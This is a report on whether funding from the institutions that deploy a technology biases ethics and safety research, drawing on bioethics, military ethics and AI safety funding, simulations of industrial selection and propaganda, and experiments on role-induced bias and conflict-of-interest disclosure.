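# Ethics and safety research paid for by the institution that deploys the technology: does the funding change what is judged acceptable?

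## What commissioned ethics research is and how its influence could be detected

Companies, ministries and agencies that make or use a contentious technology often pay for research on whether, and how, they may acceptably use it. Drug companies pay bioethicists, who study the ethics of medicine and biology. Defence ministries pay philosophers and lawyers to think about weapons, and AI companies pay researchers to study the safety of AI models. This report uses *commissioned ethics research* for all such work. The *deploying institution* makes or uses the technology, and the *sponsor* pays for a given study, by grant, contract, gift, endowed chair or salary. In commissioned ethics research, they are the same party. The people judging a technology are therefore paid by someone who would like a particular judgement, and critics have long suspected that this shifts what they judge acceptable.

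Bioethicists have argued publicly about corporate funding of their work for more than two decades. In *Should Journals Publish Industry-Funded Bioethics Articles?*, Elliott (2005) reported that drug and biotechnology companies had begun to fund bioethics centres, lectureships, consultants, advisory panels, conferences and private regulatory boards. Two professional societies convened a task force on consulting for companies. Its members published their conclusions in Brody, Dubbler and colleagues' *Bioethics Consultation in the Private Sector*, but the societies did not endorse those conclusions. In *Bioethics Consultation for Pharmaceutical Corporations*, Rasmussen (2006) wrote that the field still had no agreement on whether such consulting was permissible and no body to accredit bioethicists.

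Armed forces buy ethics research from universities and also convene their own advisers. For instance, academics in Arizona and New South Wales have a contract from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to work on military ethics and autonomous systems, as ASU News reported in *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025). The military setting is unusual in that the ministry that wants a weapon also writes much of the policy on its use and keeps much of the evidence secret.

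AI companies employ safety researchers, fund outside researchers, and let some outsiders test their models. Much of this work looks like engineering, such as measuring how often a model gives out dangerous instructions. But whether that rate is low enough for release is a judgement about acceptable risk, and on that question the AI researcher is in much the same position as the bioethicist.

### Who picks the question and who controls publication

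With a grant, the sponsor usually names a broad theme, and researchers propose their own questions and publish without asking permission. The sponsor influences the research by choosing whom to fund, but it can give up that choice too. In 2026 OpenAI put $7.5 million into The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK government's AI Security Institute had created for research on keeping AI systems to their intended goals. OpenAI stated in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money would not influence the selection process and would only let the fund support more of the projects that experts had already vetted.

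A contract gives the sponsor more control, because the sponsor writes the task. In its call for proposals for the *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), DARPA asked for ways to measure the ethical performance of autonomous weapons and gave bidders the Defense Department's own five ethical principles to start from. Bidders could propose further principles. The agency also expected to require winners to get its permission before publishing any results.

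An endowed chair is among the funding arrangements that give a sponsor the least control. The donor names the field, the university appoints the professor, and the professor then chooses questions and publishes freely. But a sponsor may create a chair in anticipation of a particular controversy, and applicants may have no way of knowing this, as Herzog, Hoijtink and colleagues point out in *When There's no Fun in Funding*.

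An institution that sets up an advisory panel normally picks the members, sets the agenda and supplies the papers. Under the original terms that the British Ministry of Defence (2020) drew up for its AI ethics panel, the ministry's top civil servant chaired the panel and decided whether a conflict of interest disqualified a member. Members joined by invitation, the panel had no decision-making power, and outside members could not disclose its discussions. By contrast, *Assessing Corporate Bioethics* (Brian, 2012), a study of ethics committees at three firms, found that one firm, a stem-cell company, let its committee members write about it wherever they liked.

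The employer pays in-house teams a salary, sets their priorities and decides which of their work to release. Brian found that Eli Lilly, whose bioethics committee consists mostly of employees, kept the committee's position papers private to avoid giving away a competitive advantage.

An outside evaluator examines a particular product, often before release. The evaluator and the company negotiate what to test, what access the evaluator gets, and whether the company may redact or delay the report. Some outside evaluators are *embedded evaluators*, who work inside an AI company with access to its systems or staff.

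*Editorial control* is the power to decide what a report contains and whether it is published, and it is not always clear from the formal terms who has it. Lisa Bero, who studies bias in research, presented figures on drug trials at a National Academies workshop, summarized in *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023). Sponsors were involved in the design of 92 percent of 200 industry-funded trials and in the data analysis of 73 percent. Only a third of 80 academic authors said that the author made the final decision about what was published.

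### The case for letting deployers pay

The best reason to take a company's money is access. OpenAI argues that companies like itself are uniquely placed to do safety research that needs the newest models and a lot of computing power. It also concedes that it has no advantage in many kinds of inquiry, which was its reason for funding outsiders. Access matters in medicine too. Brian notes that industry spends more on biomedical research and development than the US government does, so bioethicists who refuse to deal with companies will miss most of the decisions that matter.

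Whoever profits from a risky product arguably also has a duty to the public to pay for research into its harms, and it would be odd for taxpayers to cover the whole cost. David Michaels, a professor of public health and a fierce critic of industry-funded science, argues in the National Academies' *Example of Funder Influence on Health Research* (2023) that producers of hazardous chemicals should pay for the research but have no control over it. His model is the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from both the car industry and the US Environmental Protection Agency.

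Often nobody else offers to pay for the research. One defender of company fees, in *Bioethicists turn critical spotlight on themselves*, observed that hospitals pay ethicists for their opinions too, and that "All money comes from somewhere." If the alternative to a sponsored study is no study, even a somewhat slanted one may be worth having. A similar argument, that someone worse will take the job if a good ethicist declines it, could justify taking part in almost anything, and Herzog and colleagues distrust it.

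Scholars disagree about the value of these partnerships. Holman, in *What, Me Worry?* (2021), compared a review of the research-policy literature, which finds them mostly beneficial, with a review of the philosophy of science literature, which finds them mostly corrosive. Each review has more than 100 references, with none in common. The research-policy scholars measure publication counts and journal rankings, and academics who work with industry do well on both, at least until such projects exceed 30 to 40 percent of their work. Holman objects that a count of papers does not show whether the papers are right. Holman also cites evidence that industry-funded researchers were twice as likely as others to refuse requests for data or materials, and to delay publication.

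The arguments from access, duty and scarcity are good arguments for using sponsors' money and data, but much weaker ones for letting sponsors control the research question or the published text. The need for secrecy is sometimes a stronger argument for control. DARPA's stated reason for its permission rule, for example, was that results might reveal how military systems perform.

### Why an ethical verdict is hard to check

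In a drug trial, investigators choose an outcome in advance, such as deaths within a year, and then count how often it occurs. If a company's trial makes its drug look better than it is, a later trial can show that. Ethics, according to Rasmussen, has no reproducible test to settle disputes about core moral values and no way to check afterwards whether an ethicist's advice was correct. The people involved may be more satisfied, but that is weak evidence that they did the right thing.

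Companies run into the same problem when they try to assess their own ethicists. Mackie, Taylor and colleagues (2006), in *Lessons on Ethical Decision Making from the Bioscience Industry*, interviewed more than 100 managers and executives at 13 firms and had meant to compare how well their various ethics arrangements worked. Too few of the firms had evaluated theirs for a comparison to be possible. (Each firm also approved its own case study before publication, which is a small instance of editorial control in its own right.)

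Ethics research may be slanted without containing any mistake that a reviewer could find. The slant may be in the framing, meaning which questions the researchers ask and which answers they treat as open, including "do not deploy". Herzog and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, where questions about accountable use can crowd out the question of whether anyone needs the cars. A researcher can answer the accountability question honestly and well and still leave the sponsor's plans unchanged.

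Four questions help to locate influence in any particular case:

1. What did the researchers ask?
2. Which answers did they treat as open, and was "do not deploy" one of them?
3. What did they conclude?
4. What did they or the sponsor then publish, and what did the institution do about it?

Bero divides the research process in much the same way, into the question, the method, the conduct of the study and its publication. In ethics research, the range of answers left open plays much of the role that method plays in a clinical trial.

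Suppose a ministry hires a philosopher to work out how much human supervision an armed drone needs. The philosopher compares several arrangements and argues for the strictest, and the ministry publishes the report and adopts it. The ministry looks good on the third and fourth questions, but the contract took the use of the drone as given. That may be fine if a parliament had already debated the purchase. If not, readers could easily mistake the report for ethical approval of the drone, which no one gave.

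### Selection, pressure and what a comparison can reveal

Sponsored researchers are usually criticised for having a *conflict of interest*. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* gives the standard definition: a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest, such as income or advancement, will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one, such as sound research or the welfare of patients. The conflict exists even if the professional's judgement is unaffected. People can also be influenced without noticing, and outsiders can rarely establish their motives, so neither the existence of a conflict nor a sincere denial settles whether anything went wrong.

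Researchers look for a *funding effect*, a systematic difference between sponsored and unsponsored work, whatever its cause. In an invented example, a hundred ethicists with company funding and a hundred without it each write one paper on the same technology. Sixty of the funded ethicists and forty of the others conclude that the technology is acceptable. The *relative risk* is the ratio of the two proportions, 0.60 divided by 0.40, or 1.5. A value of 1 would mean no difference. The word "risk" comes from epidemiology and here means the chance of a favourable verdict.

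Another sample of 200 papers would give a somewhat different ratio. A 95 percent *confidence interval* expresses that uncertainty. If researchers drew many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true ratio. The standard calculation takes the logarithm of 1.5, adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(1/60 − 1/100 + 1/40 − 1/100), and converts the results back to ratios. The interval runs from about 1.1 to 2.0, which excludes 1, so chance alone is a poor explanation. With ten papers in each group and counts of six and four, the ratio would still be 1.5, but the interval would run from about 0.6 to 3.7, which includes 1 and is therefore compatible with no difference.

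So the larger sample does show a funding effect. What caused it? Here are two histories that both end in sixty against forty.

In the first case, 100 of the 200 ethicists already found the technology acceptable. The company read the ethicists' earlier work and funded 60 who found it acceptable and 40 who were sceptical. Nobody changed their mind. This is *selection*, in which the sponsor funds people, topics or methods that already tend to favour its position.

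In the second case, only 80 of the 200 found the technology acceptable. The company funded 100 people at random, 40 of them supporters and 60 sceptics. Twenty of the sceptics then switched to supporting the technology because they liked the money or feared losing it. This is *pressure*, where the money changes what a researcher asks, concludes or publishes.

The published papers look identical in both histories, so a more precise relative risk cannot distinguish between them. Bero makes the general point about medicine, where such comparisons show that a funding bias exists but don't explain how it arises. Other explanations would also fit the same numbers. For instance, the sponsored ethicists might have been given an easier question.

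A company can easily select the ethics opinion it wants. Rasmussen, who calls this "cherry picking", says the literature contains reasonable arguments on most sides, so a company need only find an author whose published view suits it and ask for an opinion. The author answers honestly and may never learn why the company asked. Michael West, who set up the stem-cell company's ethics board, said of such panels, "It all depends on who you pick." Brian thinks the remark is obvious rather than sinister, since no firm will hire someone who rejects its whole project, and adds that governments also choose panel members for their views. Staff who helped to create a US federal bioethics commission told Brian that they had deliberately chosen a mostly liberal membership because abortion politics had ended its predecessor.

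The prospect of funding can put pressure on researchers who have taken no money. Adrian Hernandez, a clinical research dean at Duke University, described at the National Academies workshop how a researcher with a valuable dataset might drift towards questions that would suit a future funder. A comparison of sponsored and unsponsored research would count that researcher as unsponsored and so understate the effect of money.

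To tell selection from pressure, we need to know what the researchers thought before they were funded, assign funding at random, or obtain records or accounts of how the research was done. Bero's list of such sources includes study protocols that can be compared with the published articles, internal company documents revealed by lawsuits, and interviews with researchers and funders. The distinction also matters for remedies, because a rule that protects researchers from retaliation would help against pressure but not against selection, where every author already wrote what they believed.

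## Formal models: how funding can shift a field without changing anyone's mind

Philosophers of science have built computer simulations in which a sponsor shifts a whole field by selection alone, without corrupting anyone. Such a simulation can show what would follow from stated assumptions, but not that this has happened anywhere. The modeller can also rule out pressure completely by programming researchers whose beliefs do not respond to money, which no study of real people can do.

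### A hundred ethicists

A company can shift the balance of published opinion by funding researchers who already agree with it. Suppose that 100 ethicists study a technology and 30 of them find it permissible. Each writes one paper a year, so 30 percent of the papers are by ethicists who find it permissible. The company then funds 20 of those 30, and with the extra time and assistants each of the 20 writes three papers a year. They now produce 60 papers, the ten unfunded ethicists who agree with them produce ten, and the 70 who disagree produce 70. The share of papers by ethicists who find the technology permissible has risen to 70 out of 140, or 50 percent, though nobody changed their mind. Anyone who judged opinion in the field by its journals would think it was evenly split, when only 30 percent of the ethicists hold that view.

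Now suppose that ten ethicists, picked at random, retire each year, and that new posts follow publication counts, so the ten newcomers hold each view in proportion to its share of the papers. In the first year, on average, three of the ethicists who retire and five of the newcomers find the technology permissible, so the number who hold that view rises from 30 to 32. If the company keeps funding 20 people, the number reaches about 48 after ten years and 61 after twenty, and eventually approaches 100. Without the company, the number would stay at 30 on average. If the company stopped paying after ten years, the number would stay near 48, because newcomers would be learning from a field that had already changed.

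### The heart-drug case

Holman and Bruner (2017) named this process *industrial selection* in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*. They argue that three conditions are enough to bias a field of honest researchers: the researchers start with different views, the system rewards merit, and industry can choose whom to fund.

Their historical case is a class of drugs for arrhythmias, or irregular heartbeats. An arrhythmia preceded most heart attacks, so many cardiologists expected suppressing arrhythmias to prevent the attacks. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard cautiously limited treatment to high-risk patients and judged the drugs by whether patients died, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle instead measured whether a drug suppressed the arrhythmia, which took days or weeks and cost far less.

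Drug companies approached Morganroth and Winkle. Manufacturers organised a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate such drugs and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. Researchers with other views attended but did not get to present. After Winkle identified potentially deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. The researchers who kept their funding published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on the agency's advisory panels. By the mid-1980s even cardiologists without industry money were using the quick measure. In 1989 a randomised trial found that the drugs sharply increased the risk of death. They had probably killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

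Morganroth recommended the same method in 1986 as he had in 1978, before he worked with industry. Holman and Bruner conclude that such researchers could honestly deny holding their views because of the money. That seems right about Morganroth, but others in the field may still have felt pressure, since Winkle's cancelled contracts were a fairly clear warning to anyone who heard about them.

### The simulation

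Holman and Bruner therefore built a model in which no one can pressure the researchers. Twenty simulated researchers compare giving a drug, which succeeds 45 percent of the time, with withholding it, which succeeds 50 percent of the time. In each round, every researcher tries the option they currently think is better 50 to 100 times, depending on how productive they are. They then revise their beliefs using their own results and those of colleagues they are in contact with, following Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

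The researchers' methods differ. For each researcher, the program draws a success rate for each option from a bell curve centred on the true rate. A wider curve represents a field with more diverse methods. With one researcher's method, the drug might succeed 50 percent of the time and withholding it 47 percent, so that researcher will honestly report that the drug works better.

In each round, there is a 2 percent chance that someone leaves the field and a newcomer takes their place. The newcomer copies the method of an existing researcher. The probability of copying researcher *k* is *E*ₖ / Σ*E*, where *E*ₖ is the number of trials *k* runs and Σ*E* is the total run by all the researchers the newcomer could copy. So a researcher who runs twice as many trials as another is twice as likely to pass on their method.

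The model then adds a sponsor, which funds every researcher whose method overestimates the drug's success rate by more than three percentage points. Each grant pays for either 20 or 100 extra trials per round. With the larger grant, a researcher who would have run 75 trials runs 175. Colleagues then see more than twice as much of that researcher's data, and newcomers are more than twice as likely to copy the method. The grant does not change the recipient's beliefs or method.

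With the sponsor present, the community settled on the better option less often, and less often still when the grants were larger. If all the researchers used the same method, the sponsor had no basis for choosing among them and made no difference. Even without a sponsor, many communities with varied methods agreed on the worse option, so the sponsor's effect is how much more often equally diverse communities did so with a sponsor. Holman and Bruner found the same pattern whether the researchers were in contact with many colleagues or few.

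### When independent funding makes things worse

Adding public money, the obvious remedy, made the research community do worse in Holman and Bruner's model. Their public funder, modelled on the US National Science Foundation, supported anyone who ran more than 75 trials a round. Industry grants in these runs were worth 20 trials, so a researcher who could manage only 60 alone would reach 80 with the company's help and qualify for public money too, while an unfunded colleague with 70 would get nothing. The public funder ended up giving more money to researchers the company already supported.

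Public funding helped the community considerably when the funder ignored industry-funded trials. The same would be true for the hundred ethicists. A research council that ranked them by publications would give its first 20 grants to the 20 whom the company already funds. If it left sponsored papers out of the count, it would have no reason to prefer those 20. In the heart-drug case, many of the industry-funded researchers also held grants from the US National Institutes of Health.

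Guidance on accepting industry money recommends protection for whistle-blowers, freedom to publish and outside oversight, but these safeguards would have done little in the case of the heart drugs. Nobody had any misconduct to report, cardiologists with dissenting views went to the conferences, and a federal agency oversaw the whole process.

### A sponsor that has to learn whom to fund

In Holman and Bruner's simulation, the sponsor knows from the start how each researcher's method leans. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, objected that no real sponsor has this information and suspected that the assumption produced the result. They tested this suspicion with *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards.

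Their simulation has 100 scientists and runs for 400 cycles. The scientists test a true hypothesis that the sponsor would like them to reject. Each has a fixed probability of confirming it, drawn from a bell curve centred on 55 percent. The sponsor starts with no information about the scientists and keeps a score for each one, which goes up when a funded study comes out in its favour and down when it doesn't. It learns nothing about scientists it has not funded, so it chooses at random half the time to avoid committing too early to those who gave it a lucky result.

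The sponsor still succeeded, which the modellers had not expected. When it was the only funder, it drew scientists away from the true hypothesis, and if their methods varied enough, it could bring them to agree on the false one. A funder that chose scientists purely at random led them to the truth. When both funders were active, the sponsor could succeed only if the scientists' methods were more varied. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto suggest that research funders consider lotteries, normally among proposals that have already passed a quality check. They did not simulate a merit-based funder, so they could not compare one directly with a lottery.

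The bias also arises differently in the two simulations. In the earlier one, money makes favourable researchers more productive and gives them more successors. In the later one, scientists never change their methods and do research only if someone funds them, so a sponsor acting alone controls all the evidence. It can also fund as many scientists as it likes. That is a poor description of ethics, where a paper requires little beyond time and a library, and the runs with two funders are a better guide. The original objection is also weaker in ethics, because a company can find out where ethicists stand by reading their work, which is what Rasmussen's "cherry picking" depends on.

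### Selective release

A sponsor can also leave the research unchanged and choose which finished work to publicise. Suppose a company asks five ethicists for independent reviews, and each review has a 30 percent chance of being favourable. The chance that all five are unfavourable is 0.7⁵, or 17 percent, so the company has an 83 percent chance of getting at least one favourable review to publicise. With ten reviews the chance is 97 percent. These figures assume the reviewers reach their verdicts independently. Colleagues with the same training would tend to agree, which would lower the company's chances.

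Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, modelled the tobacco industry's tactic of selectively sharing genuine research. Simulated scientists test whether a new option, which is in fact slightly better, beats a familiar one that succeeds half the time. Policy makers do no research of their own, start out sceptical and hear from some of the scientists. A propagandist also sends them every genuine result that, by chance, favours the familiar option. Under many settings, the scientists converged on the truth while the policy makers became almost certain that the familiar option was better.

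One of their settings has 20 scientists who each run ten trials per round, and a new option that succeeds 55 percent of the time. About 26 percent of results will then point the wrong way by chance, or roughly five per round. If a policy maker hears from ten of the scientists directly and also gets those five misleading results from the propagandist, the odds they give to the truth will typically fall by about two-thirds each round. If they hear from all 20, the odds will more than double. (The policy maker sometimes counts the same result twice here. The modellers also ran a version without double counting, and the propagandist was weaker but still effective.)

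Small studies are more likely to come out wrong, which helps the propagandist whether it shares other people's results or produces its own. With 1,000 trials to run, a sponsor that does its own research does best to run 1,000 studies of one trial each and publish only the 450 or so that come out wrong. A single study of 1,000 trials would almost certainly give the right answer, and the sponsor would have nothing to publish. But Weatherall and colleagues found that passing on other people's results was often more effective, as well as cheaper and harder to detect. In the ethics example, the company could send the regulator the favourable papers that thirty ethicists have already written, without commissioning any itself.

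The simulated policy makers never allow for the fact that someone chose what to show them. By contrast, *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) models an evaluator who expects a researcher to report selectively and corrects for it. When accepting a treatment is costly enough, the evaluator is still worse off than with honest reporting. In some cases the researcher loses too, because the evaluator stops trusting good results, and both would gain from rules that made manipulation impossible.

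Suppose reviewers approve of an acceptable technology 70 percent of the time and of an unacceptable one 30 percent of the time. An undecided regulator who sees a single favourable review should become 70 percent confident that the technology is acceptable. If the regulator knows that the company commissioned five reviews and would release a favourable one if it had one, seeing that review should raise confidence to only about 55 percent. If the company releases none of the five, confidence should drop to about 1 percent. A public register of commissioned reviews would therefore be useful even if the reviews themselves stayed private.

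### Industrial distraction

A sponsor may also fund accurate research that misleads, typically by drawing attention to other causes of a harm that its product helps to cause. Coca-Cola, for example, has funded and promoted studies of how exercise affects weight. Exercise does affect weight, and much of the research was sound. O'Connor and Freeborn (2025) call this kind of research "industrial distraction" in their paper *Industrial Distraction*.

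In their example, someone is 60 percent confident that sugary drinks lead to obesity and 40 percent confident that inactivity does. When the person learns that obesity has risen, they become more confident in both explanations, and their confidence that sugary drinks are a cause rises to 77 percent. The person then learns for certain that inactivity leads to obesity. That leaves less for sugary drinks to explain, so confidence in that explanation falls to 63 percent. Statisticians call this *explaining away*, and it requires no false statement or mistake in reasoning.

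But if inactivity really does cause obesity, this person may simply have become better informed. O'Connor and Freeborn reply that companies supply too much evidence about one cause and too little about the other. The reply is reasonable, but it relies on research on sugar that nobody did or nobody heard about, which is not part of the numerical example. Showing that a real funding programme distracted people would require some evidence of what was missing.

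Sponsors can also direct attention to the side effects of a policy they dislike. Politicians backed by oil and gas interests have publicised the harm that wind turbines do to birds and whales, which scientists do take seriously. O'Connor and Freeborn assign a value of +1 to the climate benefit of wind power, with a probability of 0.8, and −1 to the harm to birds. If the probability of that harm rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the expected value of wind power falls from 0.3 to −0.1 and the policy looks like a mistake. This result depends on giving the two effects equal weight. If the harm to birds counted half as much as the climate benefit, the expected value would still be 0.35 even at the higher probability. How to weigh the two is an ethical judgement that research on birds cannot settle, however accurate it is.

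Distraction and selection often go together, as when Coca-Cola promoted academics who already favoured its message about exercise. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) argues that technology companies do something similar when they support research on user behaviour instead of product design. Counts of real publications can help show how common such patterns are. In ethics, research is more likely to lose sight of a question, such as whether anyone needs self-driving cars, than of a cause.

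### Do the models apply to ethics?

Most of these simulations count each new result as further evidence. A second trial with the same result does make a conclusion more probable, but a second paper with the same argument adds almost nothing. Readers of an ethics paper can also check whether its conclusion follows, because they have the whole argument in front of them, whereas readers of a drug trial cannot see results that the company left out. Someone who reads all 140 papers in the ethicist example can avoid being misled by the 50 percent figure by asking how many distinct arguments the papers contain and how good those arguments are.

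How far this protects the field depends on how many people read that way. Suppose half of the newcomers judge the arguments for themselves, and 30 percent of that half find the technology permissible, while the other half still adopt views in proportion to the papers. The number of ethicists who find it permissible then levels off at about 46 instead of approaching 100. Independent judgement greatly reduces the drift but does not eliminate it. Newcomers in real fields seem to inherit something from their teachers. In AI safety, for example, *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes fellowships that train junior researchers effectively but reflect the field's narrow range of methods.

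Funding could also affect which arguments people come up with. *Opinion Polarization by Learning from Social Feedback* (2017) summarises an account by Sunstein, in which a group that leans one way draws on a limited pool of arguments, mostly for its own side, and so leans further that way as it talks. In *An Argument Communication Model of Polarization and Ideological Alignment* (2018), simulated people process each other's arguments without bias, yet still polarise if they talk mainly to people who think like them. A sponsor that pays capable people to look for arguments on one side could make the pool lopsided in much the same way. The 70 sceptical ethicists would struggle to correct this, because they write 70 papers a year between them and answering each of the 60 funded papers would use up nearly all of that.

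Modellers have also begun to simulate scientists who share arguments instead of data. In *Industry Influencing Collective Scientific Reasoning*, industry either steers these scientists towards uninformative experiments or releases only misleading findings. Industry influence remained a plausible threat even under very optimistic assumptions. The simulated scientists still disagree about facts that an experiment could reveal, so the model is less useful for understanding disagreements over values.

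The models can also prove only so much about ethics, because ethics has no equivalent of the trial that exposed the heart drugs. They measure damage as distance from the correct answer, which the programmer knows. In the ethicist example nobody knows the correct answer, and if the original 30 were right, the company's money improved the field. We can say that the balance of opinion moved because of what suited the company, but not that it moved away from the truth.

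If companies can tilt a literature without corrupting anyone, the remedies have to apply to the whole field. O'Connor and Freeborn suggest a public body that collects industry money and decides which researchers receive it. Economists have tested a similar arrangement with auditors. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* describes a more modest proposal, a recent open letter from philosophers, with more than 150 signatories, that calls on philosophy journals to require authors to disclose their ties to industry. Disclosure is little help in judging whether a particular argument is sound, but it would let others work out how much of a literature companies had paid for. A public funder that wanted to ignore sponsored work would need the same information, and Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto doubt that current disclosures are reliable enough to provide it.

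## Controlled experiments on paid judgement, disclosure and who pays

Holman and Bruner modelled researchers who could not respond to money, so any bias in the model had to come from selection. Experimenters can instead rule out selection by assigning experts to sides at random, so that the two groups start out with the same views on average. If their conclusions then differ by more than chance would explain, working for a particular side must have caused the difference.

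### Hired by the prosecution or the defence

Lawyers look for psychologists who seem likely to support their case, so comparing experts in real trials mixes the effect of this selection with any effect of working for one side, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains. Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, avoided this problem by deceiving the experts. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' case files, and led some to believe they were consulting for the prosecution and others for the defence. Each expert scored every offender on two widely used risk-assessment scales.

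The experts who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they worked for the defence. The largest gap between the two groups' average scores was 0.85 standard deviations (*d* = 0.85), where the standard deviation measures how widely scores vary within a group. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

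The gap was wider on the PCL-R, a checklist of psychopathic traits that relies on clinical inference, than on the more structured Static-99R, according to Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training*. Two scales are too few to establish a general rule. But if allegiance matters more where the scorer has more discretion, ethical judgements could be especially vulnerable to it, because ethics has no scoring manual.

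Murrie and colleagues paid all the experts, so they measured the effect of who hired them, not the effect of being paid. Some experts may have hoped for more work from the same lawyers. Others may have wanted to help the people they thought they were working for, and a rule against retaliation would not change that.

Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reported that the experts did not recognise their own bias, even after Murrie and his co-author Marcus Boccaccini sent them the scores so that they could see how they compared.

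### What people call fair

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, asked people what would be fair, which is closer to a moral judgement than a risk score is. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, and Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, describe the procedure. Pairs of law and public policy students read 27 pages of testimony from a Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000 after an accident. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver.

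Before they negotiated, the students wrote down what settlement a neutral third party would consider fair. They also guessed how much a real judge, who had read the same pages, had awarded ($30,560). A guess within $5,000 earned a $1 bonus, and the experimenters promised not to show either figure to the other side, so nobody had a reason to bluff. The pair then had 30 minutes to settle, and each of them paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal.

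Students who knew their role before they read the case disagreed about both figures, each in their own favour. Other pairs learned their roles only after reading the case and writing down both figures, and they settled more often and more quickly. The hypothesis behind this design, according to Autor, is that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. Because the second group did both things before learning their roles, we cannot tell from the experiment whether reading the case first or writing down the figures protected them from bias.

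If the same holds for research, it matters when the funding arrives. Morganroth, the heart-drug researcher, had settled on his method before industry approached him. A doctoral student who first learns about a technology while funded by its maker is more like the students who knew their side from the start, and may be easier to influence without ever changing their mind.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, used the same lawsuit to test a remedy on 98 business students. In the 26 pairs who negotiated as usual, the plaintiff's guess at the award exceeded the defendant's by $21,783 on average, and 35 percent of pairs failed to settle. In the other 23 pairs, each student first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. The average gap was $4,676, and only one pair failed to settle. With so few pairs, the 95 percent confidence interval for that gap runs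 from about −$7,000 to $17,000, so the exercise helped a good deal but may not have removed the bias.

In the researchers' earlier work, merely telling students about the bias had made no difference. The students expected their opponents to be biased but thought they themselves were immune.

Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, cites *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019), a later laboratory replication of the fairness experiment. Spamann's own experiment tests judgements about how to interpret the law, which are more like ethical judgements than estimates of damages are. In groups of three, 391 law students staged a Supreme Court argument about insider trading. One student argued for the government, another for the defendant, and a third played a justice. Each student then predicted, in an anonymous survey, who would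 win the real case.

Half of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 20 percent of those who had argued against it and 40 percent of the justices. The 30-point gap between the two sets of advocates had a confidence interval of 19 to 41 points. Most of them had received their role and the case materials less than an hour earlier. Nobody paid them to take a side, and each had just heard a classmate's best arguments for the other side.

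Spamann reminded some students that their job as advocates was over and asked for the view of a "neutral, sober observer". The gap was 26 points with the reminder and 31 without it. Chance could easily explain that difference, but the sample was too small to rule out a useful benefit from the reminder. Spamann also notes that a 30-point gap is compatible with 70 percent of the students being unbiased, since a minority who come to believe their side's view could produce the whole effect.

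*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* suggests that ten minutes of advocacy could change a private prediction because arguments people have made in one role come to mind more easily when they later take on another. Its example is an auditor who has just pitched for a client's business. An ethicist who helps a company prepare the case for a product and then sits on the panel that reviews it would be in a similar position. This bias may arise even when there is no prize to win. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2014) describes an experiment in which participants leaned towards their assigned side in their own verdicts, although they knew that the judge had already decided the case.

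### Advisers who disclose a conflict

Disclosure is the usual remedy for a conflict of interest. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure by asking students to estimate the value of jars of coins. Cain's doctoral dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the full procedure and results.

The 147 Carnegie Mellon University undergraduates acted either as advisers or as estimators. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that every jar held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, with an adviser's written suggestion in hand, and earned more the closer they came to its true value. One group of advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. The rest earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and for half of these, the estimator could read about this incentive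 in a note in large bold type under the suggestion. All advisers also gave their own private estimates and earned more when these were accurate. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy (disclosed) | Adviser paid for high guesses (not disclosed) | Adviser paid for high guesses (disclosed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
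| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers with a conflict of interest inflated their suggestions about twice as much when the estimator knew about the conflict. Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4.00. Estimators moved only about $2.50 further from the advice, and that shift could have been chance. They made larger errors and earned less, although the drop in earnings narrowly missed statistical significance.

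Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. In *strategic exaggeration*, advisers inflate their advice because they expect the audience to discount it. In *moral licensing*, they feel freer to mislead people who have had fair warning. The same team examined both mechanisms further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

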